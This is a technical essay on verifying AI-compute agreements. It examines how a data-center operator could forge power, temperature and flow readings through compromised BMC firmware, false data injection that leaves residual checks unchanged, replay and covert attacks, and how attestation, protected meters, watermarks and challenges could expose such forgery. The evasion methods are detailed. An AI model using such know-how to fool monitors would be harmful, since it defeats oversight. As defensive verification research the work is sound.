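Security teams reasonably worry most about flaws that need no login. A verifier has nearly the opposite priorities, because it has to consider that the operator itself may be cheating. The operator already has every password, so a login bypass gives it nothing new, except perhaps the excuse that an unknown intruder caused the false readings. A flaw that allows code the manufacturer never approved to run would help the operator, who has the administrator login that such flaws require.

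An operator may also find such flaws before the manufacturer does. NVIDIA's researchers took apart a BMC firmware package common in data centers, without the source code, and they found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks. The security team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, found the Supermicro flaw of June and reported it to Supermicro. A company that planned to deceive a verifier could have kept it secret.

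### PMFault: reaching the processor's voltage

PMFault, an attack Chen and Oswald published in 2023, went beyond the BMC's software to the server's power supply. The main board they tested, a Supermicro X11SSL-CF, had no effective signature check on BMC firmware, so altered firmware could send commands to the voltage regulator. An attacker could get in with a BMC login or, without one, through full control of the server's operating system.

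Chen and Oswald ran their own program on the BMC and used it to lower the processor's voltage until it made errors. They used these errors to attack SGX, an Intel feature meant to protect a calculation even from the server's own administrator. In 253 automated tests they caused 194 faults, and 66 of the faulty results were enough to work out the protected program's secret key. In a separate experiment they raised the voltage to about 2.84 volts, against a specified maximum of 1.52, and destroyed two processors. They confirmed the voltage with an oscilloscope attached to the board.

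The researchers could also crash two more models of the same Supermicro generation, and could shut down an ASRock board but not control its voltage precisely. The attack did not work on the next-generation Supermicro X12DPi-NT6, which checked firmware signatures properly, filtered commands to the regulator, and kept the regulator off the wires that the processor could reach. Chen and Oswald warned that the update process might still contain unknown flaws. Ivanov later got altered firmware onto another board of that generation, the X12STW-F, but he did not try to reach the voltage regulator, so his attack did not test the other two protections.

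PMFault lowered the actual voltage, and Chen and Oswald did not try to make the BMC report a different number. The more important result for monitoring is that, on these boards, someone who controlled the server's operating system could also install new BMC firmware. On a rented server that could be the customer, so if a verifier compared the customer's readings with the cloud company's BMC readings, the customer could have written both.

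### From a compromised controller to a false reading

There is good evidence that attackers have taken over BMCs outside the laboratory. CISA has put the AMI flaw on its list, which it does only when it has evidence that somebody is using a flaw, though its notice does not identify the victims or describe what the attackers did. The clearer case is iLOBleed, malware that hides in the firmware of iLO 4, a version of HPE's BMC. Moore's timeline credits the discovery to the company Amnpardaz in 2021, and Help Net Security reports that researchers have tied the malware to destructive attacks on servers. Lava also found an iLO 4 login page where somebody had replaced the security notice with a ransom demand, though nobody has confirmed whether the attacker encrypted any data.

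The conclusion that a compromised BMC could report false sensor values is an inference from how the BMC works, but a strong one. The readings reach the network only through the BMC's software. Ivanov, and separately Chen and Oswald, replaced parts of that software on real boards, and changing a number before sending it is much easier than what they did. Even with a working sensor, the BMC could measure 900 watts and answer every query with 400.

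Making the false readings convincing would be harder. They would have to vary as real ones do, and the BMC would have to keep using the true temperatures to run the fans, or the server might overheat. Stuxnet had a similar problem, since its code needed a true pressure reading to stop at the right time while it fed everyone false ones.

None of these attacks involved faking power, temperature and network data together. Chen and Oswald changed a voltage, Ivanov proved that his code would run, and Moore's attacks gained control of the server. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because people who study BMCs are usually looking for ways to break in. Attackers who steal data or demand a ransom also have little reason to forge a temperature reading, whereas an operator hiding computation would have a strong reason to do so.

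A convincing demonstration would need more than one altered BMC. Suppose that all 72 GPUs in the NVIDIA rack described earlier drew 1,000 watts each while the BMCs in its 18 servers reported 160 watts, roughly the figure for an idle chip. The hidden power would be

72 × (1,000 − 160) = 60,480 watts, or about 60 kW.

The rack's power shelves measure their own output and would show the missing 60 kW unless somebody altered their controllers too. The NVLink switches would also keep counting traffic from chips that were supposed to be idle.

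### What measured boot and attestation can establish

A verifier could ask for proof that a BMC is running approved software. A computer starts in stages, with a small program loading a larger one, which loads the next. In measured boot, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A protected chip combines each fingerprint with the value it already holds:

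new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next program),

where H is the hash function. Software can add to this record but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, so an altered program cannot remove its own fingerprint afterwards.

In attestation, an outside verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the record together with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with the value that approved firmware should produce. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot save a good answer and replay it after changing the firmware.

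Measured boot can reveal altered firmware that passed a faulty signature check, because it records a fingerprint of whatever runs. But it works only if the first program in the chain is genuine. On the X12STW-F, Ivanov replaced the bootloader, one of the earliest programs to run, and an altered bootloader could record false fingerprints for everything after it. The first measurement therefore has to be made by hardware or by code that no update can change.

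An attestation also covers only the components that somebody chose to measure. Chen and Oswald point out that Intel's attestation for SGX did not cover the BMC, whose firmware sat on a separate chip, so a customer could have received a valid attestation while the BMC was causing errors in the protected calculation. The record usually describes only the software that started, so it would not show that an intruder had used a login flaw to change values in a running BMC's memory. A fingerprint of the software may also leave out the BMC's settings, which change in normal use. Langner thinks false calibration settings were enough to mislead the pressure controllers at Natanz.

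Even a complete attestation doesn't show whether the approved software reports accurate readings. A large data center operator can build its own BMC firmware from the OpenBMC code. If that firmware took 30% off every power reading, and the operator supplied the fingerprint that the verifier expected, the attestation would pass every time. To detect this, the verifier would need to inspect the source code, compile it independently and get the same fingerprint, which works only if the build process always produces an identical file from the same code. Reviewers could still miss a problem in the code. OpenBMC's code, for example, was public long before Moore described its login flaw.

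The last difficulty is with the sensor. Many power sensors measure current by passing it through a resistor of known, very small resistance and measuring the voltage drop across it. The firmware then calculates

power = supply voltage × (voltage drop ÷ resistance).

Suppose a server draws 20 amperes at 50 volts, or 1,000 watts, and the current passes through a 0.5-milliohm resistor. The voltage across the resistor is 10 millivolts. If the firmware assumes the resistor is 1 milliohm, it calculates 10 amperes and reports 500 watts. Every program on the BMC could be genuine, and the arithmetic would be correct. The verifier would find the error only by measuring the current separately or testing the board under a known load.

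## Why can false readings pass a check against the laws of physics?

A verifier that cannot test every meter can still check whether the readings are physically possible together. Energy is conserved, so the meters in a building's halls should add up to the meter on its electricity supply. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so the cooling water should carry away about as much energy as the meters recorded. If the operator understates only one reading, the totals will not match. But an operator that can change all the readings can choose a false set that is physically consistent, such as the readings a smaller data center would produce.

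Power companies have long used such checks to find broken meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that someone who knows the layout of a grid can alter its readings without changing the check's result. The paper called this a false data injection attack.

### The residual test

A grid's control center collects readings from many meters and calculates the grid state that best fits them. Engineers call this state estimation, and they call the unknown quantities state variables. There are normally more readings than state variables, so a faulty meter's reading will be inconsistent with the others.

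Suppose that a data center has two halls, one drawing 4 megawatts (MW) and the other 6. Each hall has its own meter, and a main meter on the supply shows the total of 10. The state variables are the power of the two halls, x₁ and x₂. Ignoring losses in the cables, the three meters should read

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂, z₃ = x₁ + x₂.

Engineers write any system of this kind as

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of state variables and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers, called a matrix, that describes how each reading depends on the state variables. In this example it has three rows: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

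The software looks for the estimate x̂ that brings Hx̂ as close as possible to the actual readings. It minimizes the sum of the squared differences, usually giving more weight to the more accurate meters. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W holds the weights. The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residual. A residual test combines them into one number, the length of the residual, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

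Even an honest site has some residual because no meter is perfect. If the errors follow a bell curve, engineers can calculate how large the residual is likely to get by chance and set the threshold to match. Suppose each of the three meters is typically wrong by about 0.1 MW and the verifier accepts a false alarm in 1% of checks. The alarm would then go off when the main meter and the sum of the hall meters differ by more than about 0.45 MW.

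### Changing the readings without changing the residual

A forger adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. Random amounts would probably set off the alarm. But the forger can instead decide how much each state variable should appear to change, write these changes as a list c, and set a = Hc. The estimate then moves by exactly c:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c.

The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

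The two Hc terms cancel, leaving the original residual, including the ordinary meter errors. If the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the false ones will pass too. A stricter threshold or different weights would not help.

In the two-hall example, an operator that wants to hide 3 MW in the second hall chooses c = (0, −3). Multiplying by H gives a = (0, −3, −3), so the meters read 4, 3 and 7. Because 4 + 3 = 7, the best fit is 4 and 3, and the residual is zero.

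Now suppose the verifier owns the main meter. The operator can still change the hall meters but not the main one, so the readings are 4, 3 and 10 MW. The best fit spreads the missing 3 MW across all three readings, giving 5 MW and 4 MW for the halls and 9 MW for the total. The residual is (−1, −1, 1), with a length of about 1.7 MW. With the meter errors assumed above, the alarm threshold is about 0.26 MW, so the verifier would easily catch the discrepancy.

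The residual does not show which meter is wrong, though. All three entries are the same size, and they would be identical if the hall meters were right and the main meter read 3 MW too high. The verifier attributes the error to the hall meters only because it trusts the main meter, which is its own. If it gives the main meter overwhelming weight, the best fit for the halls is 5.5 MW and 4.5 MW. The total is correct, but the figure for each hall is wrong.

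Even if the operator doesn't control the main meter, it can still misreport how power is split between the halls. If it reports 7 MW for the first hall and 3 MW for the second, the total still matches the main meter's 10 MW, so the residual is zero. The false split would matter if the operator had declared that the first hall ran ordinary web services and the second ran AI.

### How many meters a forger needs

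Liu and colleagues proved that, with m meters and n state variables, a forger who controls any m − n + 1 of the meters can always find a set of changes that passes the check. In the two-hall example, that is any two of the three meters.

A forger who can choose the meters usually needs far fewer. The team simulated attacks on five standard power grid models, each named for its number of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The fourth column of the table gives the formula's result for each grid.

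| Test grid | State variables | Meters | Always enough, whichever they are | Enough when well chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

Four meters were enough even in the largest grid because most parts of a grid are not directly connected. Each state variable affects only a few nearby meters, so a forger who changes one variable has to adjust only those. An ordinary computer found a suitable set of meters for the 300-bus grid in about 0.1 seconds. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives an example based on the 14-bus grid in which two meters are enough, probably because it has fewer spare meters that could expose the false readings.

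A forger who controls a random set of meters does worse. With 30% of the meters, Liu and colleagues' simulated attacker succeeded about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid but only about 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid. Forging specific values also takes more meters. Giving one chosen state variable a chosen false value took up to 27 meters in the 300-bus grid, and falsifying ten variables at once took between 55 and 140.

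These were simulations using a simplified linear model of a grid. Liu and colleagues also stress that the attack is hard for an outsider, who has to learn the layout of the grid and get into the right meters. The operator of a data center already knows its layout and controls its meters. The verifier may well need the operator's drawings to write down H.

### Adding heat to the check

The verifier could make the forger's job harder by including the cooling system. The heat that water carries away is

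Q = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise.

If the water warms by 10 degrees on its way through the halls, and its heat capacity is the same as in the rack example earlier, removing 10 MW takes

10,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 239 kilograms a second.

Removing 7 MW of heat would take a flow of only about 167 kilograms a second. An operator that falsifies the power meters but leaves the cooling readings alone reports 7 MW of electricity and 10 MW of heat. To make the two agree, it has to report either a flow of 167 kilograms a second or a temperature rise of 7 degrees, or change both by smaller amounts.

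An operator who falsifies the water's flow or temperature may have to falsify other readings too. The power a pump needs in a fixed loop of pipes falls roughly with the cube of the flow, so if the reported flow drops to 70%, the reported pump power should drop to about a third. If the operator falsifies the temperature, the readings from the cooling towers or chillers outside would have to match. But the building-management system handles most of these readings, so falsifying more of them may not require control of any more systems.

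The heat equation is not linear, because it multiplies flow by temperature, but the same trick still works. If h(x) stands for the readings that a state x would produce, the forger adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings. The residual at the false state x̂ + c then equals the residual of the true readings at x̂, and the best fit cannot have a larger one. The forger now has to know the true state and recalculate the false amounts as it changes, whereas in the linear case the same a would work all day. An operator with access to its own true readings can make these calculations automatically.

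The heat check is also less precise than the electrical one. An error of half a degree in a 10-degree rise changes the calculated heat by 5%, or 0.5 MW in this example. Some heat escapes into the air instead of the water. Water also stores heat, so the heat leaving the site in any one hour need not match the electricity used in that hour. An undeclared 3 MW load produces 10.8 billion joules in an hour, enough to warm 500 tonnes of water by about 5 degrees. Over months, storage on this scale makes almost no difference.

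*Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who may add or subtract a constant 2 °C at a temperature sensor, make a flow reading drift slowly, or lock a valve in place. If the temperature rise is 10 °C, a 2 °C error would hide 2 MW out of 10. The attacker may also change several points at once to avoid simple residual alarms. The paper assumes that the attacker can alter the data before it reaches the detector but cannot alter the detector itself. A verifier that ran its own trusted software on readings supplied by the operator would be in the same position.

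Some published demonstrations use false readings that are easy to spot. In *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), researchers changed the temperature reading for the circulating water in a simulated nuclear plant from about 14.77 °C to 200 °C. The false value passed through a PLC to a digital twin, a computer model that displays the current state of the plant. The digital twin marked the sensor in bright red, so anyone looking at the display would have noticed. But it would also have displayed a believable false temperature.

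### Systems that change over time

The checks so far compare readings taken at the same moment, but a verifier can also check whether readings change over time as they should. If a pump speeds up, the flow should rise, and the water should then leave the halls a little cooler. Software can predict each reading from earlier readings and commands, and raise an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction.

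How hard it is to pass this check with false readings depends on what the attacker knows and can access or change. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks by three resources: knowledge of how the system works, access to its data, and the ability to change that data or the equipment. The table covers the attacks in the paper.

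| Attack | What the attacker does | Knowledge of the system needed | Needs to read its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Blocks readings or commands | None | No |
| Replay | Records readings and plays them back | None for the false readings | Yes |
| Bias injection | Slowly adds a constant error, kept below the alarm threshold | Limited | No |
| Zero-dynamics | Sends commands whose effects cancel out at the sensors | Exact model of the plant | No |
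| Covert | Controls the plant and removes the effects from the readings | Full model | Yes |

Teixeira and colleagues write that their replay scenario covers one of Stuxnet's modes of operation, presumably the attack on gas pressure with its looped recording. They also mention an earlier experiment in which somebody pumped water out of an irrigation system while falsifying the water level readings. If an attacker can replay only some of the readings, the others may contradict them, and the attacker may need to know more about the plant to prevent this.

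A verifier may also be able to expose a replay by changing something on purpose, because old readings don't respond to new events. The covert attack described in *A decoupled feedback structure for covertly appropriating networked control systems* (Smith, 2011) does not have this weakness. The attacker adds its own commands to those of the legitimate controller, uses a model of the plant to calculate how its commands will change the readings, and subtracts that change.

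Let P stand for the effect of commands on the readings, u for the controller's commands, v for the attacker's commands and d for outside disturbances. If the plant is linear and the attacker's model is exact, the controller receives

P(u + v) + d − Pv = Pu + d.

The controller receives exactly the readings it would receive without the attacker. Disturbances and the effects of the controller's own commands still appear in them as usual, so Smith concludes that even test signals would not reveal the attack.

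Smith simulated the attack on two irrigation canals, 2 and 4 kilometers long, with gates that control the flow of water into each. After 50 minutes the attacker lowered the water in the first canal from 0.64 to 0.54 meters, while the controller kept receiving readings of about 0.64. When the controller later tried to raise the level to 0.94 meters, the readings showed 0.94 but the real level settled at 0.84. The only visible sign was an error of 0.03 meters in the second canal's reading for about ten minutes at the start of the attack.

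Smith argues that this error would be impossible to notice among ordinary noise and small disturbances. This may be optimistic, since the disturbance in the simulation moved the first canal by only about 0.02 meters. The simulation also left out sensor noise and used a linear model of the canals. A real attacker's model would contain errors, though Smith says the attack tolerates errors small enough for the controller to handle.

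Teixeira and colleagues assume that a covert attacker knows the plant, the controller and the alarm system. In Smith's version, the attacker needs only a model of the plant. A data center operator could get such a model by running a computation openly, recording how the power, temperature and flow change, and subtracting those changes from its readings whenever it runs the computation in secret. Unlike a replayed recording, the reported temperatures would still rise in hot weather and respond to the declared work. The model would have to be accurate across many combinations of load and weather, since errors would accumulate over months of monitoring.

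Monitoring the network for intruders may not reveal such attacks. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), a study of false data in nuclear reactor signals, notes that an attacker can inject previously captured readings without disrupting communication or setting off network alarms. Under an AI agreement, there might be no intruder to detect.

### Protecting some of the sensors

A verifier can prevent false data injection without securing every sensor. A forger cannot change the readings of protected meters, so any false state must be consistent with them. If those readings are enough to determine every state variable, only the true state fits them. Otherwise, some false state will also fit.

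The number of meters to protect therefore equals the number of state variables. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a review of research in the field, reports that protecting this many is both necessary and sufficient. In Liu and colleagues' test grids, that is between 24% and 30% of the meters, or 299 out of 1,122 in the largest grid. In the two-hall example it is two out of three, so a verifier that owned the main meter would have to add one hall meter to prevent the false split.

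The protected meters also have to supply different information from one another, because two meters on the same cable count as one. According to the review, meters that record the power entering or leaving a connection point matter more than meters on the lines between those points.

The review also says that finding the smallest protected set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method for large cases. This difficulty seems to apply only to partial protection. Full protection is straightforward, because an engineer can add meters one at a time and keep each one that provides new information. But a power company may not be able to afford hundreds of secure meters. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes work by Dán and colleagues on choosing which meters to protect on a limited budget. Protecting fewer meters than there are state variables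 raises the number of meters a forger must compromise but cannot rule out an attack.

Another option is to protect only the quantities that matter. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) presents methods for finding sets of meters that prevent undetectable changes to chosen state variables, leaving the rest exposed. If an agreement limits only a site's total power, protecting the main meter is enough in the two-hall example. This protects the verifier against false readings but doesn't show what the power was used for.

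Some researchers reduce the number further by assuming how the forger will behave. *Protection Against Graph-Based False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems* (2023) finds a small set of measurements that would block one type of attack, in which the false values vary smoothly across the grid. It leaves the best defense against a wider range of smooth attacks to future research. A verifier should be cautious about relying on these smaller sets, because the operator could choose a different attack.

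In AI verification, the operator would have to agree to each protected sensor and be unable to alter it. Calculating the smallest set of protected sensors could therefore be useful in negotiations, since it shows how few foreign instruments a site would need to accept.

### Limiting what an undetected forger can do

A verifier can limit the size of false readings even if it cannot prevent them all. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the alarm threshold, and always stays just below it. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero, so they instead measure how far the attacker can push the system in a given time, and compare this with the average time between false alarms. A good detector keeps that distance small without constantly disturbing the staff with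 false alarms.

Most of the earlier studies they reviewed used a stateless test, which checks each residual separately and ignores the past. An attacker can then keep the residual just below the threshold forever. A stateful test remembers past residuals. One common version keeps a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + |residual| − allowance).

The allowance is slightly larger than the usual residual at an honest site, so S stays near zero in normal operation. Small persistent errors add up until S passes the threshold.

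For example, suppose a verifier compares its main meter with the operator's hall meters once a minute. If the check judges each comparison separately and raises an alarm above 0.5 MW, the operator could leave almost 0.5 MW unexplained all the time, or about 360 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. If the check instead keeps a running total of the unexplained power above 0.1 MW and raises an alarm when that total passes 0.5 MW, the operator could exceed 0.1 MW only briefly. The unexplained energy would then be about 72 megawatt-hours a month, a fifth as much. These figures are invented and ignore random meter errors.

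Urbina and colleagues tested stateless and stateful checks on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker made a tank's water level appear to rise more slowly than it did. The controller closed the inlet at a reading of 0.8 meters and the tank overflowed at 1.1 meters, so a spill required a reading 0.3 meters too low. Under the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented spills with one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

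Better models also helped the defender. In another experiment, an attacker trying to make the water dangerously acidic without being detected needed more than five minutes when the test used the most detailed model of the process, but less than three with a simpler one. Using network traffic recorded at a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers, the team found that a model trained on two closely related signals restricted the attacker more than a model of one signal, but they assumed that the attacker had compromised only one of the two. At a data center, power and coolant temperature are closely related, but comparing them would add little protection if the operator could rewrite both.

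A verifier may also want a limit that applies to every possible detector. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025), a study of chemical plants, uses a measure called ε-stealthiness. As a detector collects more readings, it can usually keep catching an attack while its chance of a false alarm falls exponentially. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector can keep catching it while making that chance fall faster than the rate ε. If ε were 0.001 per reading, the chance of a false alarm could fall to 1% only after roughly 4,600 readings, or about three days at one a minute. A verifier could collect far more readings than that during an undeclared computation that lasted for months.

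Collecting readings for longer helps expose false ones only if they differ systematically, even if slightly, from what the model predicts. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly the predicted values. The residual, which is the difference between the reported and predicted values, would then stay at zero apart from ordinary noise, whatever the plant was really doing.

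## Can a challenge expose replayed readings?

If staff at Natanz had briefly opened a valve during the attack on gas pressure, the looped readings would have shown no change. Engineers use this weakness of replayed data in a continuous test, where a controller makes small random changes to its commands and checks that the readings change to match. The test catches simple replays but fails against a party that can measure the true response and edit it before passing it on, as a data center operator could.

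### Why the ordinary test misses a replay

Sinopoli, in *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, compares an attacker who replays steady-state readings to intruders who replay security video during a break-in.

A residual test might seem likely to notice the replay, because the old readings come from a different time. But suppose a controller keeps a room at a target temperature and takes one reading a minute. Let y be the reading and p the software's prediction of it, both in degrees above the target. The software takes the midpoint of p and y as its best estimate of the temperature, then adjusts the cooling to remove 60% of the estimated excess. Its next prediction is therefore

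new p = 0.4 × (p + y) ÷ 2 = 0.2p + 0.2y.

The software calculates each prediction only from earlier predictions and readings, so during a replay it calculates them from the recording. The first prediction might differ by 1 degree from the one the software made when the readings were new. A minute later the difference is 0.2 degrees, then 0.04, then 0.008. After that, the predictions and residuals are almost the same as the old ones. Those residuals passed the test the first time, so the alarm goes off only as often as it would by chance.

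The replay succeeds because the factor of 0.2 is less than 1. In a system with several linked quantities, the corresponding factor can be greater than 1, and the difference would then grow and expose the replay.

### A secret signal in the commands

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, known only to the defender, to a controller's commands. Engineers call this a physical watermark. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, describe the scheme as an addition to two standard tools: the Kalman filter, which estimates a system's condition from noisy readings, and the linear quadratic regulator, which chooses commands by weighing errors against the effort of correcting them.

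In the example, the controller adds a random amount m to the cooling command each minute. It knows m, so it includes it in the prediction:

new p = 0.2p + 0.2y + m.

If the readings are genuine, the room warms or cools by m and the residual stays the same. During a replay, the readings contain the effects of the old watermark while the predictions contain those of the new one. The difference between the old and new predictions no longer fades, because each minute adds another mismatch between the watermarks.

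Mo and Sinopoli's detector, called a chi-squared detector, adds up the squared residuals over a number of readings:

g = sum of (y − p)² ÷ S,

where S is the average squared residual at an honest site. Over N readings, g averages N if the readings are honest. If they are replayed and the watermark's variance is M, it averages

N × (1 + 2M ÷ (0.96 × S)).

The 0.96 is 1 − 0.2². The factor of 2 appears because the readings contain the old watermark and lack the new one, and both add to the error.

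The table shows this test applied to the room, with invented figures. The temperature drifts at random by about 0.1 °C a minute, the thermometer's typical error is 0.14 °C, and the threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of checks on genuine readings.

| Watermark's standard deviation | Room temperature's standard deviation | Chance of catching a replay in 10 readings | Chance in 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
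| None | 0.15 °C | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 °C | 0.18 °C | 28% | 91% |
| 0.2 °C | 0.26 °C | 82% | Nearly 100% |

The second column shows the drawback. A stronger watermark catches replays sooner but makes the room's temperature less steady and the cooling equipment work harder.

Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, later applied model-based checks to the supervisory systems that run industrial sites. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, presented an algorithm that learns the system's unknown parameters while the system runs. They proved that it converges to the watermark that best balances detection and control performance. This would suit a verifier that doesn't trust the operator's drawings, but if the operator were already falsifying the readings, the algorithm would learn from false data.

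Other designs change the signal or remove it. Sánchez, Rotondo and colleagues, in *Detection of replay attacks in cyber-physical systems using a frequency-based signature*, add a smooth wave whose frequency changes over time and check whether the same changes appear in the system's response. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) feeds back an estimate of the system's state after a random delay. It claims only that the method "holds promise" of detecting attacks better than ordinary watermarks, with less loss of performance. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) adds no signal and analyzes the frequencies in signals that pass through a noisy communication channel. This avoids the loss of performance, but at a data center the operator would own the channel.

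### How long a power watermark takes to show

A watermark in a data center's power use would have to be detected among much larger ordinary changes in load. If the watermark has a standard deviation of 0.1 MW and the rest of the load has one of 0.5 MW, nobody could see the watermark on a graph, but somebody who knows it could find it with a correlation test.

The test multiplies each watermark value by the simultaneous power reading's deviation from its average, then averages the products. Ordinary load changes are unrelated to the watermark, so their products tend to cancel. Live readings also contain the watermark, and its product with itself is always positive. The result should therefore be about 0.1² = 0.01 for live readings and about zero for replayed ones.

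Chance still moves the result. Its standard deviation for replayed data is about

0.1 × 0.5 ÷ √N,

where N is the number of independent samples. With 900 samples this is 0.05 ÷ 30, or about 0.0017, so the honest and replayed results are about six standard deviations apart. In general, the gap is √N times the ratio of the watermark to the other variation.

A verifier that sets the threshold halfway between the two results is about as likely to miss a replay as to accuse an honest site.

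| Independent samples | Time at one a minute | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of each kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 | 16% |
| 225 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 3 | 6.7% |
| 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4 | 2.3% |
| 900 | 15 hours | 6 | 0.13% |

A verifier that repeated the 900-sample test all year would complete about 584 tests and expect fewer than one false alarm. The test might take longer, because the load in one minute is usually close to the load in the minute before. If ordinary changes in load were unrelated only when they were at least five minutes apart, collecting 900 independent samples would take about three days. Predicting part of the load from the declared work would shorten the test, because halving the unexplained variation cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter.

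The operator could produce this watermark by switching 0.2 MW of equipment on or off at random. Using the earlier figures of 160 watts for an idle GPU and 1,000 watts for a busy one, that takes about 240 GPUs. They would use an extra 0.1 MW on average, or 1% of the consumption of a 10 MW site. The operator could avoid wasting some of this energy by varying the timing of useful jobs instead of running pointless ones.

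### Sensors that work together

Replay is a crude attack because the false readings ignore what is happening now. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) covers compromised sensors that share all their data and can report anything. Its method also adds a secret random signal to the commands, but checks the readings in two ways.

In a simple version, the defender takes the change in a reading from one moment to the next and subtracts the part that the ordinary commands explain. What remains should be the watermark m plus random disturbances n. If the sensors add a false amount v, the remainder is m + n + v. The defender knows m and the usual size of the disturbances, and checks that over a long record

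average of (n + v)² = average of n²

average of (m + n + v)² = average of m² + average of n².

Together, these equations require v to be uncorrelated with m. The sensors can observe only the sum m + n, so they cannot make v follow the disturbances without also making it follow the watermark. Therefore v must also be uncorrelated with n, and by the first equation the average of v² must be 0.

Satchidanandan and Kumar show that, under appropriate conditions, sensors that avoid detection can add only distortion with an average power of zero, however they collude. That average is taken over a very long record, so the result does not rule out brief falsifications or establish how quickly a real plant would catch one.

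The two checks also miss the covert attack that Smith simulated on irrigation canals. A data center operator could subtract the effect of a hidden load from its readings and leave the watermark and the disturbances in place.

### Switching off a sensor's transmitter

Some sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back, as an ultrasonic flow meter does with pulses of sound in a pipe. An attacker can fool such a sensor without touching its software by sending it a false signal. PyCRA, a method that Yasser Shoukry and colleagues published in 2015, switches off the sensor's transmitter at random moments. If the sensor still receives a signal, that signal must be coming from somewhere else.

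A challenge works only if the attacker cannot react in time. The sensor's electronics take measurements at intervals, so an attacker with faster electronics can notice that the sensor's signal has gone silent and stop transmitting before the next measurement. Researchers who later examined PyCRA reported a weakness and disputed its designers' claim that it was robust.

PyCRA could help protect a verifier's own flow meter from a false signal sent through the coolant pipe. But it would not detect altered firmware in a meter that the operator controls, because the firmware could report no signal whenever the transmitter was off. It also would not work on an ordinary thermometer, which has no transmitter to switch off.

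### Where the verifier has to measure the response

*Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, proposes active detection against attackers who know the system well enough to pass passive tests. The defender has an advantage because it can change the system and the attacker doesn't know what it will do next.

In a data center, the operator has to learn about the challenge because its own machines carry it out. If the challenge is unpredictable, the operator can't prepare a false response in advance, but it can still forge one when the challenge arrives. Suppose the site draws 10 MW and the operator reports 7 MW. The verifier asks for extra work that raises the true load to 10.2 MW. The operator's software reads the new load from its meters, subtracts 3 MW and reports 7.2 MW. The reported rise has the right size and timing, and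 the operator didn't need a model to produce it. A tight deadline would not help much, because software can do the subtraction far faster than most power meters report readings.

The verifier therefore has to measure the response with its own meter, on a path the operator cannot alter. A secure meter already shows the total load, but a challenge can add two kinds of information.

If the requested work should add 1 MW but the verifier's meter shows a rise of only 0.6 MW, some of the electricity may be coming through a cable the verifier doesn't know about.

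The operator may also pause hidden work to make room for the requested job. If 0.3 MW of hidden work stops when the verifier requests a 0.5 MW job, the load rises by only 0.2 MW. To avoid this shortfall, the operator would need enough idle machines for the job or would have to use extra power elsewhere. The verifier's meter should record continuously, so that the operator cannot behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

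Both checks depend on knowing how much power the job should use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy per arithmetic operation on NVIDIA's A100 GPU ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. It depended mostly on the number format, and also on the values being multiplied. An operator that used data that took less energy to process than the verifier expected could make the rise too small, or use the power it saved to hide other work. The verifier would have to specify the program and its data exactly, then check the output.

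The verifier could also run the same job on its own GPU to learn what power to expect. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2% to 3%. But the operator can also change the chip's clock speed and voltage, and they estimate that this could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. An outside power meter cannot measure either setting.

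An external meter can still distinguish kinds of work. Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) placed a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that senses changing current, on a GPU's supply. He recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A detector that learned only from the permitted work, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

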